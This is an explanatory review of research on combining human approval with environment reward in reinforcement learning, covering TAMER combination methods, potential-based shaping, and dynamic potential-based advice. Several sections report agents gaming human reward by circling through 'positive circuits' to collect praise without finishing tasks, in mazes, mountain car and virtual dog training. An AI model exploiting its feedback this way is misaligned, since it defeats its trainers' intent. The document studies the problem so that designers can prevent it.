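Action biasing earned the most reward over the full run with both human models and essentially tied for the best performance at the end. Control sharing earned the second most over the full run. Only these two methods earned more total reward than an agent that simply obeyed the best trainer's model. Reward shaping and Q augmentation also beat plain Sarsa(λ). Setting the initial Q-values helped a little, but not reliably. The extra action helped with the best trainer's model but hurt with the typical one, and the extra feature made learning worse in every condition.

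Knox and Stone gave plain Sarsa(λ) 1,000 episodes, twice as many as the combined agents. Most of the methods that had beaten it at 500 episodes still finished ahead, so their gains did not come only from a faster start.

With a table of Q-values, Wiewiora's equivalence would make method 3 the same agent as Q augmentation, apart from the overall level at which the values start. Here, however, Q was a weighted sum of overlapping features, trained on 100,000 random state-action pairs to imitate Ĥ. The imitation would have been imperfect, and later updates in one state would have changed it in others, whereas Q augmentation kept an exact copy of Ĥ. This difference may explain method 3's weakness. Knox and Stone suggest another cause, that they had tuned Sarsa(λ)'s settings for its usual starting point, which hurt the methods that changed its initial Q-function (2, 3 and 5).

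Reward shaping may have done well partly because of the task. Each step carried a penalty of 1, and Ĥ lay between −1 and 1 in these experiments. At a weight of 1, even full approval only cancels the penalty, so no loop can earn a net gain. At a weight of 10, a well-approved loop could earn up to 9 per step. The fading weight is meant to remove this danger, but it shrinks only when an episode ends. If the agent kept looping instead of finishing, the weight would stay the same unless a time limit ended the episode.

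### A potential made from approval

Knox and Stone called Method 8 a "good-faith attempt" to turn Ĥ into a potential function. For each state, it keeps only the highest approval that Ĥ predicts for any action, and it rewards the agent for changes in that value.

The idea is well motivated, because if Ĥ(s, a) were the optimal Q-value of the action, the largest Ĥ in a state would be that state's optimal value, which is the ideal potential. Method 8 therefore in effect tests whether human approval behaves like a Q-value across states.

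Method 8's formula lacks the discount factor. Potential-based shaping adds γφ(s′) − φ(s) on each step, and method 8 adds (1 − γ)φ(s′) more than that. The surplus is an ordinary reward for being in states with high predicted approval. It vanishes if γ is 1. Otherwise, its discounted total over a run can't exceed c times the largest φ, so when c is 1 it is smaller than the car's penalty for one time step, but when c is 100 it could matter.

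Knox and Stone point out that mountain car also violates one assumption of the 1999 theorem. Without discounting, the theorem requires every policy to eventually end the episode, but some mountain car policies never reach the goal. The violation seems harmless in practice, because the undiscounted changes in φ around any closed loop sum to zero while the agent still receives −1 per step, so looping only lowers its total reward.

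Method 8 changed the results less than any of the other seven. It gave a small improvement with the best trainer's model and almost none with the typical trainer's model. Knox and Stone's explanation is that human approval mostly indicates which actions are better within a state and carries little information about which states are better. They add that trainers may have adapted to TAMER, which does not use comparisons between states.

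The path with the door makes the explanation plausible. The best action has a predicted approval of +1 at both S and M, so the two squares have the same potential, and moving between them in either direction adds no shaping reward. Taking the maximum keeps only the most approved action, so the potential omits the person's objection to going back. A trainer who praised the right action equally everywhere would produce a flat potential, even if Ĥ ranked every action correctly. TAMER would learn the task from such a trainer, but method 8 would learn nothing from the same Ĥ.

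Comparing method 8 with Q augmentation supports the same reading. Both apply Ĥ with a constant weight, and both are forms of potential-based shaping. They differ mainly in that Q augmentation keeps the predictions for individual actions. Q augmentation clearly beat plain Sarsa(λ) and method 8 did not, which suggests that the useful information was about which action to choose.

Even so, the experiment can't show that people's signals contain no information about states. TAMER does not update its model when the person is silent, and Cobot's users went quiet once they were satisfied. φ may therefore be high in states where the trainer was still giving feedback and low in states where the trainer had stopped because they were satisfied. In that case, the trainer may know which states are better, but the model would not record it.

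The potential's scale also makes the result for method 8 hard to interpret. By Wiewiora's result, a state potential works roughly like an addition to the initial Q-values. Those started near −120, and φ lay between −1 and 1, so a scaling constant of 1 would have little effect. A large constant would have more, but Knox and Stone reported results only for each method's best constant and did not say what it was for method 8. If large constants hurt the agent's performance, tuning would have selected a small one that did almost nothing. Method 8 may therefore have been "least influential" either because its potential contained no useful information or because the information was harmful and tuning minimized its effect.

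So the result is evidence against this particular conversion, which uses a maximum over actions as the value of a state, but much weaker evidence against potentials in general.

### A second task and a range of weights

In *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, Knox and Stone (2012) returned to the four successful methods, which did not include method 8, and named them reward shaping, Q augmentation, action biasing and control sharing. They repeated the mountain car experiment, with at least 40 runs per condition, and added cart pole, a pole-balancing task with an environment reward of +1 for every step the pole stayed up. One of the authors trained the human model for cart pole.

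Knox and Stone also examined a practical problem that the 2010 study had avoided. Every method needs a weight for the human model, and the earlier results used whichever value had worked best. Someone using human advice to save training time can't first run hundreds of episodes at six different weights. The new study compared the methods across a range of weights on how badly each did at its worst weight, how wide its range of helpful weights was, and whether any weight worked in both tasks.

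Action biasing and control sharing performed best on these tests, as they had at their best weights, and neither was clearly better than the other. In both tasks they outperformed plain Sarsa(λ) and plain TAMER, over the whole run and at its end. Q augmentation came next and reward shaping last. On cart pole, reward shaping made no significant difference even at its best weight.

The cart pole result shows that reward shaping has a weakness besides loops. An episode in that task ends when the pole falls, so an agent that prolongs the episode to collect more human praise is still pursuing the goal. Knox and Stone attribute the weakness to reward shaping's indirect effect on exploration. The agent has to receive the extra reward and update its Q-values before it chooses differently. Action biasing changes the choice immediately, even in states the agent has never visited, because Ĥ generalises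 to them.

### Q augmentation as look-ahead advice

Knox and Stone noted that Q augmentation is equivalent to look-ahead advice, a method from 2003. Look-ahead advice shapes the reward with a potential that depends on actions, then adds that potential back when the agent chooses an action.

Under Q augmentation with constant β, the agent uses Q + βĤ wherever Sarsa would use Q. Look-ahead advice likewise reduces to Sarsa on Q′ + Φ, so the two methods are the same when Φ = βĤ.

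Knox and Stone state three conditions for the methods to be equivalent: Ĥ serves as the potential, there are finitely many states and actions, and the rule for choosing actions depends only on differences between Q-values, as in ε-greedy and softmax. Their two tasks have continuous states, so they describe the methods as nearly equivalent in the experiments. Yet the two updates use the same error no matter how the program stores its Q-values. The conditions seem to matter more for the theory behind look-ahead advice, including its equivalence to initial Q-values, than for the match between the two updates.

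A potential-based method had therefore been among the methods compared since 2010. It did better than adding approval to the reward, so the potential-based form helped, but it did worse than leaving the reward unchanged.

Q augmentation does worse than action biasing, even though both add the same term to the Q-values when the agent chooses an action, because its advice fades differently. In Q augmentation, as with any look-ahead advice, each update replaces a little of the advice with experience. Early experience is poor, so good advice can be lost before the agent has learned anything better. In action biasing, the agent learns Q from the environment reward alone, and the advice stays at full strength until the schedule reduces it. Bad advice also persists, so if β is large, the agent will still follow a mistaken preference in a state it has already visited a hundred times.

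The comparison does not isolate this difference. Knox and Stone faded the weight in action biasing but kept it constant in Q augmentation, so the schedule may account for some of the gap. It can't explain the whole ranking, though, because reward shaping also had a fading weight and did worst.

Action biasing doesn't need a potential function to preserve the task's optimal policy. Once the bias has faded to zero, the agent is an ordinary Sarsa agent whose earlier actions were influenced by the bias, and the usual conditions for convergence apply. Behboudian and colleagues later built policy invariant explicit shaping on a fading bias of this kind.

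### Feedback during learning

In all these experiments, the person finished training the model before the agent began learning from environment reward. The second half of the 2012 study let a person give feedback at any point while the agent was learning from both signals.

A schedule that shrinks the weight after each episode no longer works in this setting. A person may start teaching at episode 200, when about 2% of the original weight is left, or teach only part of the task. Knox and Stone wanted the model's influence to be strong where the person had recently trained the agent and weak elsewhere.

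Their solution keeps a number between 0 and 1, called a trace, for each feature of the state and action. While the person is training, each step raises the traces of the active features by 0.2 times their strength, up to a maximum of 1. On every step without training, all the traces shrink by a constant factor. The weight of the human model is

β = c_s × (e · f) / (sum of the features),

where f lists the current features, e lists their traces, and c_s sets the maximum. The fraction is an average of the traces in which the most active features count most. Suppose two features are active, with strengths 1 and 0.5, and their traces are 0.8 and 0.2. The average is (0.8 + 0.1) / 1.5 = 0.6, so with c_s = 100 the weight is 60. In a part of the task where the person has given no training, it stays near zero.

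This design also avoids the problem with the earlier schedule, because the traces shrink at every step and the influence fades even if the agent never finishes its episode. The trainer had a separate button to start and stop training, so the program still counted silence during a session as attention when it set the weight.

The test combined this weight with action biasing and control sharing. Human training began either at the first episode or after the agent had learned alone for 20 episodes in mountain car and 25 in cart pole. Sessions lasted about 8 minutes in mountain car and 15 in cart pole. Because each session required a person to be present, Knox and Stone ran only three per condition, with one of the two as the trainer.

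Every condition outperformed plain Sarsa(λ). The closest to it, control sharing on cart pole with late training, still earned almost twice as much reward. But three runs are too few for statistical significance, as Knox and Stone acknowledge, and the trainer, who designed the algorithm, knew how to teach it. The results show that the method can work with an expert trainer, but give little indication of how well it would work with the varied people who had trained the original TAMER agents.

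Agents trained early earned more reward over a full run, since they had help for longer. To test whether learning alone first had helped, Knox and Stone counted episodes from when the trainer began helping each group. Agents that had first learned alone did better in three of four comparisons and about equally well in the fourth, despite having fewer episodes with the trainer. So a person can usefully correct an agent that has already learned something without making it start again.

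With control sharing, the agent chooses each action using either the model of human approval or the learned Q-values, so it can switch between two policies several times a second. This is a drawback only with a live trainer, who then has trouble telling which behaviour they are praising with a button press. Action biasing combines the model and the Q-values, which makes the agent's behaviour steadier.

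Knox and Stone concluded that designers should use human approval to guide the choice of action, and not to alter the reward or the Q-value updates. Their evidence came from two small control tasks, one learning algorithm and three trained models in the main comparison, but the ranking of methods was consistent across them. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues went further in *Policy Shaping*, treating feedback as direct evidence about the policy.

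The same experiments also suited reward shaping fairly well. Mountain car gives a negative reward at every step, cart pole rewards the agent for staying in the episode, and the weight on approval faded with time. Many tasks have none of these protections, and people tend to praise more than they criticise. In later experiments, Knox and Stone found that this generally positive feedback can cause problems even in tasks that have no end (*Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, 2013).

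## Experiments on how human praise creates loops, 2012 to 2019

Knox and Stone studied the problem with positive feedback in experiments where a person's approval was the agent's only reward. Their agents learned the model Ĥ from key presses, as TAMER agents do, but treated each prediction as a reward and maximised the discounted sum of these rewards, rather than choosing the action with the highest predicted approval. The two methods are the same when the discount factor γ is 0, but when γ is close to 1 the agent will give up approval now for more approval later.

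In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012), Knox and Stone pointed out that designers had been discounting human reward much more heavily than programmed reward, for which γ is rarely below 0.9. Cobot's designers used 0.7, Thomaz and Breazeal 0.75, and León and colleagues 0.9. The choice of γ can determine whether a loop earns more reward than finishing the task. In the earlier robot arm example, going back and forth earns more than finishing at γ = 0.99. At γ = 0.9, which León and colleagues used, going back and forth earns only about 43, compared with 189 for finishing. That may be one reason the problem did not show up in their experiment.

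### Positive circuits

People tend to praise more than they criticise, even when the agent is doing badly. In the first quarter of Thomaz and Breazeal's training sessions, when performance was generally at its worst, 16 of 18 people gave more rewards than punishments. Knox and Stone added up the feedback from 46 people who trained TAMER agents to play Tetris or drive the mountain car. Forty-five gave more positive than negative reward, and one gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris trainers mostly gave praise even though their agents could not clear ten lines a game.

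When most feedback is positive, an agent is likely to be able to earn a net gain by following some route back to an earlier state. Knox and Stone call this a positive circuit, which is a positive reward cycle whose rewards come from a person. Without discounting, repeating the circuit forever earns infinite reward, which is more than any finite reward for reaching the goal. With γ = 0.99, a circuit that averages 0.5 per step is still worth about 50.

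A low discount factor γ helps prevent loops because a loop usually loses reward before it gains any. On the path with squares S and M and a door, the person gave +1 for moving from S to M, −0.5 for moving back and +1 for leaving. At M, the agent can leave and earn 1, or go back once and then leave, earning −0.5 + γ + γ². Going back is better when γ + γ² exceeds 1.5, so with the same feedback, the agent loops if γ is above about 0.82 and leaves if γ is lower.

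Knox and Stone first tested the effect of discounting on mountain car, using fixed models of the approval given by 19 people who had trained TAMER agents. They ran a version of Sarsa(λ) with each model at 15 discount factors, for 4,000 episodes of at most 400 steps. At γ = 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance over the last 500 episodes, and at γ = 0.99, 18 of them did. Yet with every model, agents received more predicted approval per episode at γ = 1 than at γ = 0. Knox and Stone watched the agents trained with five of the models at γ = 1, and all five went round in circuits. Since the trainers had taught agents that considered only immediate approval, they might have given different feedback to agents that looked further ahead.

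A second experiment dealt with this by having people train agents live at the discount factor being tested. Workers recruited online taught a simulated robot to find water in a maze of 30 squares, where the shortest route took 19 moves. They pressed one key to give +1 and another to give −1. The program recalculated the value of every square about 40 times per move, so the agent behaved almost optimally given its current model of the person's feedback. A failure therefore suggested a problem with what the agent was maximising rather than slow learning.

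Each session lasted until the agent had reached the water five times or made 300 moves. After exclusions, 42 trainers remained, 7 to 10 at each discount factor (γ). Knox and Stone's significance tests imply that the agent reached the water five times for all 10 trainers at γ = 0, 7 of 8 at γ = 0.7, 5 of 10 at γ = 0.9 and 1 of 7 at γ = 1.

Trainers tried to adapt. At γ = 0 all of them gave more reward than punishment, but at γ = 0.99 and γ = 1 most gave more punishment. Knox and Stone had assigned trainers to discount factors at random, so this difference suggests that trainers were responding to the agent's behaviour. One trainer at γ = 0.9 complained that only the punishment key had any effect. Even so, 35 of the 42 models contained at least one positive circuit at the end of training, including half of those from trainers who had mostly punished. The other seven came from trainers who had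 given less than 0.63 units of reward per unit of punishment.

### What the last step has to pay

The agent earns more reward from a circuit than from finishing because finishing ends the praise. The 1999 formula gives the size of this effect in the simplest case, where a person adds the same bonus c to every step. Knox and Stone's papers do not include the derivation below, but they do use the fact that adding a constant to every reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged in a task that never ends.

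Give every state the same potential, K. The shaping reward on each step is then

F = γK − K = −(1 − γ)K,

which equals c when

K = −c/(1 − γ).

A constant bonus is therefore a potential-based reward. For a bonus of c = 0.5 and a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the potential is −5 everywhere. In a task that never ends, every policy collects the same total discounted bonus of 5, so the bonus doesn't change which policy is best.

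In a task that ends, the final state must have a potential of zero, so the shaping reward on the last step is 0 − K, or c/(1 − γ). The bonus is sure to be harmless only if the agent receives 5 on the last step instead of the usual 0.5, which makes up for all the bonuses it gives up by stopping. Equivalently, the agent can receive the usual 0.5 on the last step and a further c/(1 − γ) = 5 one step later, which discounting reduces to 4.5.

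For the same bonus, the reward on the last step must be 0.5 at γ = 0, about 1.7 at γ = 0.7, 5 at γ = 0.9 and 50 at γ = 0.99. At γ = 1, no finite reward is enough. A person whose key gives +1 per press is unlikely to guess that they should press it 50 times when the agent reaches the goal. As in the trapdoor example, the last step must also give this reward however the episode ends, even if the agent falls into a pit.

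If c is negative, the agent gains by ending the episode as soon as possible. This is useful if reaching the goal is the only way to end the episode, and a trainer in the maze could succeed by punishing every move. Knox and Stone decided against converting all feedback to negative numbers because the designer would then have to know in advance that every possible ending was good.

### Tasks without an ending

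Knox and Stone's alternative was a task that did not end at the goal. When the agent reached the goal, it moved back to the start, and the algorithm credited later rewards to the decisions that had brought it there. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2015), they point out that this is equivalent to giving the agent a reward at the goal equal to the discounted value of starting again. With a constant bonus, that value includes exactly the reward the agent misses when the task ends at the goal.

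Knox and Stone repeated the maze experiment in this form with 107 trainers, between 20 and 23 at each discount factor. Performance was now about equally good at every γ below 1. At γ = 0.99, 19 of 23 trainers got the agent to the goal five times within 300 moves, compared with 12 of 23 at γ = 1. A discount factor of 1 is generally unsuitable for a task without an end. Knox and Stone describe the result at γ = 0.99 as the first successful training of an agent that valued distant human reward. Generous trainers no longer did worse, and at γ = 0.9 and below, the more successful trainers gave a higher ratio of reward to punishment.

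Valuing future reward also helped some agents cope with changes to the task. Knox and Stone took the successfully trained agents and started them from ten squares off the best route. At γ = 0.99, 18 of 19 agents reached the goal from all ten, though they may have visited more of these squares during training than other agents had. When an obstacle blocked the usual route near the goal, 9 of the 19 found another way, compared with one of 14 agents trained at γ = 0.9, one of 12 at γ = 1, and none at lower discount factors. An agent that values only immediate approval learns which moves the person liked, which helps little when it can no longer make those moves.

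Removing the ending makes a uniform bonus harmless, but it does not correct uneven praise. Suppose the door in the earlier example leads back to S. Going through it repeatedly earns an average of 1 per step, while going back and forth between S and M earns 0.25, so the agent uses the door. If the person instead gives +1 for every move, including the move back, both routes earn 1 per step and the agent has no reason to prefer the door.

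### The trouble with updating nearby states

The maze was small enough for the program to update every square many times between moves. This isn't possible in larger tasks, and most algorithms, including Q-learning and Sarsa, mainly update states near those the agent visits. In a study first published in 2013, Knox and Stone tested an agent that planned by simulating routes of 40 steps from its current square. They still used a γ of 0.99 and a task with no end, and compared 19 people who trained this agent with 22 who trained the one that updated every square.

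The agent with local updates took a median of 250 moves to reach the goal for the first time, against 70 for the other agent. All values started at 0 and most feedback was positive, so the squares the agent had already updated soon had higher values than the rest. The agent therefore stayed near them. It rarely got close to the goal, so the trainer had few chances to give feedback there.

The constant-bonus result explains why this happens even when the bonus is harmless in theory. A bonus of 0.5 per step at γ = 0.99 corresponds to a potential of −50. By Wiewiora's equivalence, an agent with a table of Q-values starting at 0 learns as if the values started at −50 and there were no bonus. A full sweep over all states corrects such low values quickly, but local updates do not. Knox and Stone suggest starting the model of human reward at an estimate of its average, which would remove much of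 this pessimism, but they did not test the idea.

Making the task continuing did not significantly improve performance in the maze when the agent used local updates. It helped on mountain car, where Knox and Stone reused the 19 fixed models with a locally updating algorithm. At γ = 0.99, the car reached the goal 153 steps sooner on average than in the episodic version. Performance still fell steadily as γ rose above 0.7.

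A last experiment, with 14 to 16 trainers in each of four groups, added a pit that was closer to the start than the goal was. Punishing every move no longer worked in the version with an ending, because it would drive the agent into the pit. The agent that updated every square again did best in the version without an ending, but in the version with one it did worse than the agent with local updates (p = 0.04 for reaching the goal ten times). Knox and Stone suspect that the agent with local updates, as the weaker planner, was less likely to find the positive circuits. They recommend valuing only immediate approval in current applications, because local updates are hard to avoid in large tasks.

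### Praise for virtual dogs

Ho, Littman and colleagues asked in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015) whether people mean their feedback as reward. A person might give a dog a biscuit to make it want another or to tell it that it did the right thing. For a single action, both purposes call for the same feedback, but over several steps only the first requires the person to avoid feedback that rewards loops.

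The researchers had people train virtual dogs on a grid of nine tiles. Each dog started in the bottom left corner and had to walk up the left side and along the top to a house in the top right corner, staying out of a garden on the other four tiles. The feedback scale ran from a mild shock (−1) to a few treats (+1), with scolding, doing nothing and praise in between. In the first experiment, 39 people judged every possible move once. Each move came from a different dog, so the judgements did not depend on a dog's history.

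A dog can make a loop by walking up the path, turning into the garden just before the house and returning to the start. This takes three correct moves, two bad ones and one that takes it out of the garden. Of the 39 people, 36 gave this loop a positive net reward, and the average was +1.20. They thought that dogs cared about more than the next treat, since 92% said that a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing.

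Two groups of 17 people each had clear but different styles. One group rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones. The other, whose style Ho and colleagues call "state training", rewarded any step onto the path, even one that led away from the house. This creates a worse loop, because a dog can walk back and forth between two path tiles and be praised for every step. Twelve of these 17 had mentioned going to the house when describing the task beforehand, so most of them had probably understood it. They may have wanted to teach the dog to stay on the path before teaching it where to go.

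The second experiment tested whether people stop rewarding such loops as a dog improves. Over eight days, 37 people trained one dog, which followed a fixed script. It improved over the first five days, was perfect on days six and seven, and went round the garden loop on day eight. Praise for correct moves had declined by then, but 24 of the 37 people still gave the loop a net reward, with an average of +0.67.

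### Dogs that respond to feedback

Ho, Cushman and colleagues extended this work with three sets of experiments in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019). The first set repeated the test of single moves with different labels on the scale. Forty people could use only physical feedback, such as shocks, rubs and biscuits, and another 40 could use only scolding and praise. In the physical group, 36 people created at least one rewarding loop, compared with 35 in the verbal group, so people used the two kinds of feedback in much the same way.

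The second set tested whether praise would fade if the dog stayed perfect for longer. After seven perfect days, 41 people gave the garden loop an average of +0.19, which was no longer clearly above zero. They still rewarded correct moves along the path, so other loops may still have given a net positive reward. This weakens the claim that people never remove loops, but by then the dog had known the task for a week. Praise that declines as the learner improves also fits a later interpretation of feedback as advantage.

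In the third set, the dogs learned from people's feedback for the first time. Each of the three experiments divided 180 people among six learning programs. Four programs maximised reward. Two of these used Q-learning and two planned ahead with a map of the grid, and one of each pair started with optimistic values. The other two programs treated feedback as evidence about which action the teacher considered correct in each state.

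These signal-reading programs started with a probability for every policy the teacher might have in mind, and updated it by Bayes' rule. If f is the feedback, the programs assumed that its likelihood was proportional to

1/(1 + e^(−2f)) for a correct action, and 1/(1 + e^(2f)) for an incorrect one.

The ratio of the two is e^(2f). Praise of 0.5 multiplies the odds that an action is correct by about 2.7, and a biscuit worth 1 multiplies them by about 7.4. Doing nothing leaves the odds unchanged. Further praise for the same action only raises the program's estimate that the action is correct, so the program gains nothing by going back to collect more.

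Each person trained a dog for ten days of at most ten steps each and was told they would earn a bonus that depended on how well the dog later performed alone. In the first experiment, the dogs took a random action 20% of the time. The second experiment removed these random actions, and the third replaced the dog with a four-year-old boy who had to reach the bathroom without walking on a white carpet.

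People taught all six programs to stay on the path, but they had much more success getting the signal-reading programs to complete the task. The reward-maximising programs tended to walk around collecting praise without entering the house. Simulated teachers who rewarded only the final step and punished mistakes could train all six programs, so the task itself was not too hard. In the first and third experiments, people had less success with the planning programs than with Q-learning, although planning is the better way to maximise reward.

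People also did not respond to the looping by cutting their praise. They did not reduce rewards for the intermediate steps more when teaching a reward-maximising program in any of the three experiments, and in the first they gave the planning programs slightly more reward than the Q-learning programs. In Knox and Stone's maze, by contrast, people punished more when the agent valued distant reward. The maze trainers could also adapt by pressing a key more or less often, whereas the dog trainers had to choose one of five responses after every step.

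Ho and colleagues conclude that people use feedback to communicate. Their results are hard to reconcile with people designing incentives competently. The results are weaker evidence of what people intended, because someone who wanted to offer incentives but didn't understand why the dog was looping might have behaved the same way. Either way, a designer has to deal with ordinary feedback that contains loops, which people often fail to remove even when the agent exploits them.

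### Reward without loops, or messages about actions

A designer can respond by converting the feedback into potential-based form, so that the agent gains nothing by looping. Another option is to treat the feedback as a statement about which action is right instead of as reward, as *Policy Shaping* does.

When human feedback is put in potential-based form, the environment reward still determines which policy is best, whatever the person meant. The environment reward also gives the agent a goal when circumstances change, as when Knox and Stone blocked the route in the maze. A program trained only on which actions a person approved of has no basis for choosing an action where it has received no feedback, unless it makes assumptions about the person's aims.

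Reading feedback as messages suits the way people teach. Ho and colleagues' participants could train the signal-reading programs without learning anything about discount factors or loops. But such a program has to rely on its teacher's feedback and interpret it correctly. If a state trainer praises a step away from the house, a program that takes praise to mean "this was the right action" will wrongly treat that step as correct. Environment reward could reveal the mistake, but the dog experiments had none.

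On the path with the door, converting the person's feedback to a potential changes the reward for leaving. With γ = 0.9, potentials of about −2.89 at S and −2.11 at M reproduce the person's signals of +1 for moving from S to M and −0.5 for moving back. The potential beyond the door must be zero, so leaving gives a reward of 2.11 instead of the person's +1. Looping and leaving are then both worth 2.89 from S, so the feedback no longer favours either.

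For the same reason, the potential-based form could not have taught the dogs in Ho and colleagues' experiment their task. Without environment reward, a dog that never enters the house does as well as one that goes straight there. The person's messages fully described the right behaviour, but a potential over states can't make that behaviour optimal.

Adding an environment reward for reaching the house would solve only part of the problem. A route through the garden takes four steps, the same as the path, so both would be optimal. The person could scold the dog every time it stepped on the flowers, but scolding in potential-based form would not make the path better than the garden in the long run. Look-ahead advice can represent the objection to each action, and the dog may then avoid the garden for a long time, but both routes remain equally good under the environment reward. If staying out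 of the garden is part of the task, the environment reward has to include it, or the program has to treat the scolding as part of the task's definition.

The potential-based form therefore suits cases where the environment reward already describes everything that matters and the person is only helping the agent find a good policy sooner. Even then, someone has to turn the person's button presses into a potential, and the presses continue while the agent learns.

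## Potentials learned while a person gives feedback, 2012 to 2015

A person who teaches an agent live gives advice a little at a time. Before the first button press, the program has no reason to give one square a higher potential than another, and each press adds information about a single move. The person may also change their mind halfway through. A potential built from such feedback therefore has to change while the agent learns from it, but the 1999 theorem covers only fixed potentials.

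In 2012, Devlin and Kudenko proved that an agent can settle on a policy before the potential has settled. Researchers had already used changing potentials for several years without a theorem to justify them. A common view, which Devlin and Kudenko trace to a 2004 thesis, was that the potential had to settle first, and most programs were built so that it did.

### Potentials with a time attached

Their formula adds the time of each visit to the potential:

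F(s, t, s′, t′) = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t),

where t is the time at which the agent arrived in s and t′ the time at which it arrived in s′. This is a dynamic potential. The proof repeats the telescoping sum of 1999. The step into a state earns γ times its potential at the moment of arrival, and the step out costs that same potential, discounted by one more step. The two amounts cancel, whatever has happened to the potential since. Only −Φ(s₀, t₀) remains, and it is the same for every run from a given start.

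The amounts added when the agent enters a state and subtracted when it leaves cancel only if the program stores the potential from the moment of arrival. Suppose the agent enters square M when its potential is 0, and the person's praise then raises the potential to 1 while the agent is still there. The program should subtract 0 when the agent leaves. If it looks up the current potential instead, it subtracts 1 that it never added, so the praise acts as a penalty. The same mistake can also reward bad behaviour. If M has a potential of 1 on arrival and the person's disapproval lowers it to 0, the program subtracts nothing when the agent leaves, and the agent keeps the reward it received on entering.

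Fading out a potential requires the same care. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* explains that if the designer multiplies the whole shaping reward by a shrinking weight w, the terms for arriving in a state and leaving it no longer cancel. The agent gains γwΦ(s′) on arrival but loses Φ(s′) times a smaller weight on departure, so it keeps a small reward for visiting states with high potentials. The designer has to treat wΦ as the potential, which gives a shaping reward of γw′Φ(s′) − wΦ(s), where w′ is the weight on arrival in s′.

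### Loops that earn something for a while

When potentials change, a square's potential may have risen by the time an agent returns to it. Suppose γ is 0.9 and all potentials start at 0 on the path with squares S and M and a door beyond M. The agent goes from S to M, and while it is there the person's feedback raises the potential of S to 1. The agent earns 0 for the step to M and 0.9 for the step back, so the loop has a discounted total of 0.81.

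This gain does not last. If the potentials stay as they are, on the next lap the agent receives −1 on leaving S and 0.9 on returning. The running total falls to 0.66 after two laps and 0.53 after three, and approaches zero. After n laps the total is 0.81ⁿ times the current potential of S. To keep it at 0.81, the person would have to raise that potential by about 23% on every lap forever, which is impossible if the potential has an upper limit. This is why the theorem for tasks without an end requires bounded potentials.

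Without discounting, the running total equals the rise in the potential of S and does not shrink. If the task ends in a state with a potential of zero, the agent loses this total on the final step.

Devlin and Kudenko tested the theorem in a maze where the shortest route took 41 steps. Each step gave a reward of −1, reaching the goal gave 100, and rewards were not discounted. For one group of agents, a square's potential was drawn at random between 0 and 50 every time an agent entered it. For another group, it was drawn between 0 and the square's distance to the goal, which on average favoured squares further away. Neither potential ever converged, yet all the agents learned the 41-step route in 100 repetitions of 1,000 episodes each. The shaped agents took longer to learn it than agents without shaping.

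This was a fairly mild test. In the first group, every square had an average potential of 25, so the shaping rewards were noise that averaged zero. In the second, they amounted to a fixed, misleading potential plus noise. In both groups, the changes did not depend on the agent's behaviour, whereas a person's feedback does.

That difference affects what the theorem guarantees. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* points out that the theorem applies to a decision process whose states include everything the potential depends on. If the potential follows a timetable, adding the time to the state is enough. If it depends on the whole history of a training session, the state has to include that history. Optimality in this much larger process is not enough to show that an ordinary learner will find the best policy for the original states.

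In practice, changing a potential during learning can make an agent that stores Q-values in a table temporarily prefer the wrong action. Suppose the door gives an environment reward of 1, all potentials are 0, and the agent has learned the correct values at M, which are 1 for leaving and 0.81 for going back. The person's feedback then raises the potential of M to 1. Both values should fall by 1, but the program updates a value only when the agent takes that action. With a learning rate of 0.1, three trips through the door lower the value of leaving to 0.73. The value of going back is still 0.81, so the agent turns back. That value then falls too, and leaving is ahead again once the values have settled at 0 for leaving and −0.19 for going back.

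Devlin and Kudenko showed in general that a change of potential can temporarily reorder the actions in this way, and that under the usual conditions for convergence this affects only exploration. But feedback from a live trainer may change the potential again before the values have converged.

Designers still rely on the theorem. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* cites it to justify improving a potential throughout training.

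### Learning a potential from praise

The 2012 theorem does not specify how to turn a person's feedback into a potential. In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues, who included Devlin, proposed a method that does this automatically, now known as dynamic potential-based advice (DPBA). It starts from an advice reward R†, which can be any bounded reward that the adviser would like the agent to receive, such as +1 for each approved action. Using R† itself as the potential would penalise the approved actions, as the 2003 formula showed. Harutyunyan and colleagues instead looked for the potential whose shaping reward equals R†:

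γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = R†(s, a).

Rearranging gives

Φ(s, a) = −R†(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′).

This has the form of the Bellman equation for Q-values, with −R† in place of the reward. The required potential is therefore the Q-function of the negated advice, and an agent can learn it with Sarsa while it learns the task. After each step, the agent chooses its next action a′ using its ordinary Q-values, and the program then makes three calculations.

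1. It updates the potential: Φₜ₊₁(s, a) = Φₜ(s, a) + β[−R†(s, a) + γΦₜ(s′, a′) − Φₜ(s, a)].
2. It computes the shaping reward from the new and old potentials: F = γΦₜ₊₁(s′, a′) − Φₜ(s, a).
3. It updates the Q-value: Qₜ₊₁(s, a) = Qₜ(s, a) + α[r + F + γQₜ(s′, a′) − Qₜ(s, a)].

Here r is the environment reward, α is the learning rate for the Q-values, and β is the learning rate for the potential. The second table roughly doubles the memory and computation.

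As a simple check, if the advice is a constant bonus c on every step of an endless task, the learned potential settles at −c/(1 − γ). The 1999 formula needs the same constant potential to reproduce a uniform bonus.

The shaping reward does not match the advice at first, because the potential starts at zero. Suppose an agent repeatedly walks from S to M and out through the door, and receives advice of +1 for each move. With γ = 0.9 and β = 0.1, the shaping rewards on its next run are as follows.

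| Runs completed | S to M | M to door |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 0.64 | 0.88 |
| 50 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

The advice takes effect at the door first and then at earlier moves, because the potential of each move depends on the potential of the next. On a longer route, the early moves would take longer to receive their full reward. Harutyunyan and colleagues therefore expected simple advice to work sooner than complicated advice.

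For this agent, the potentials settle at −1.9 for moving from S to M and −1 for leaving. If it occasionally explores by going back, and the person's signal for that is −0.5, the potential of going back is −1.21. The shaping rewards then equal the person's signals of +1, +1 and −0.5. The agent looped when the designer added these signals directly, so the method is safe only if its claim of policy invariance holds.

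The match holds only on average if the next state or action is partly random. Once Φ has converged for a fixed policy, the shaping reward is

F = R†(s, a) + γ(Φ(s′, a′) − E[Φ(s′, a′)]),

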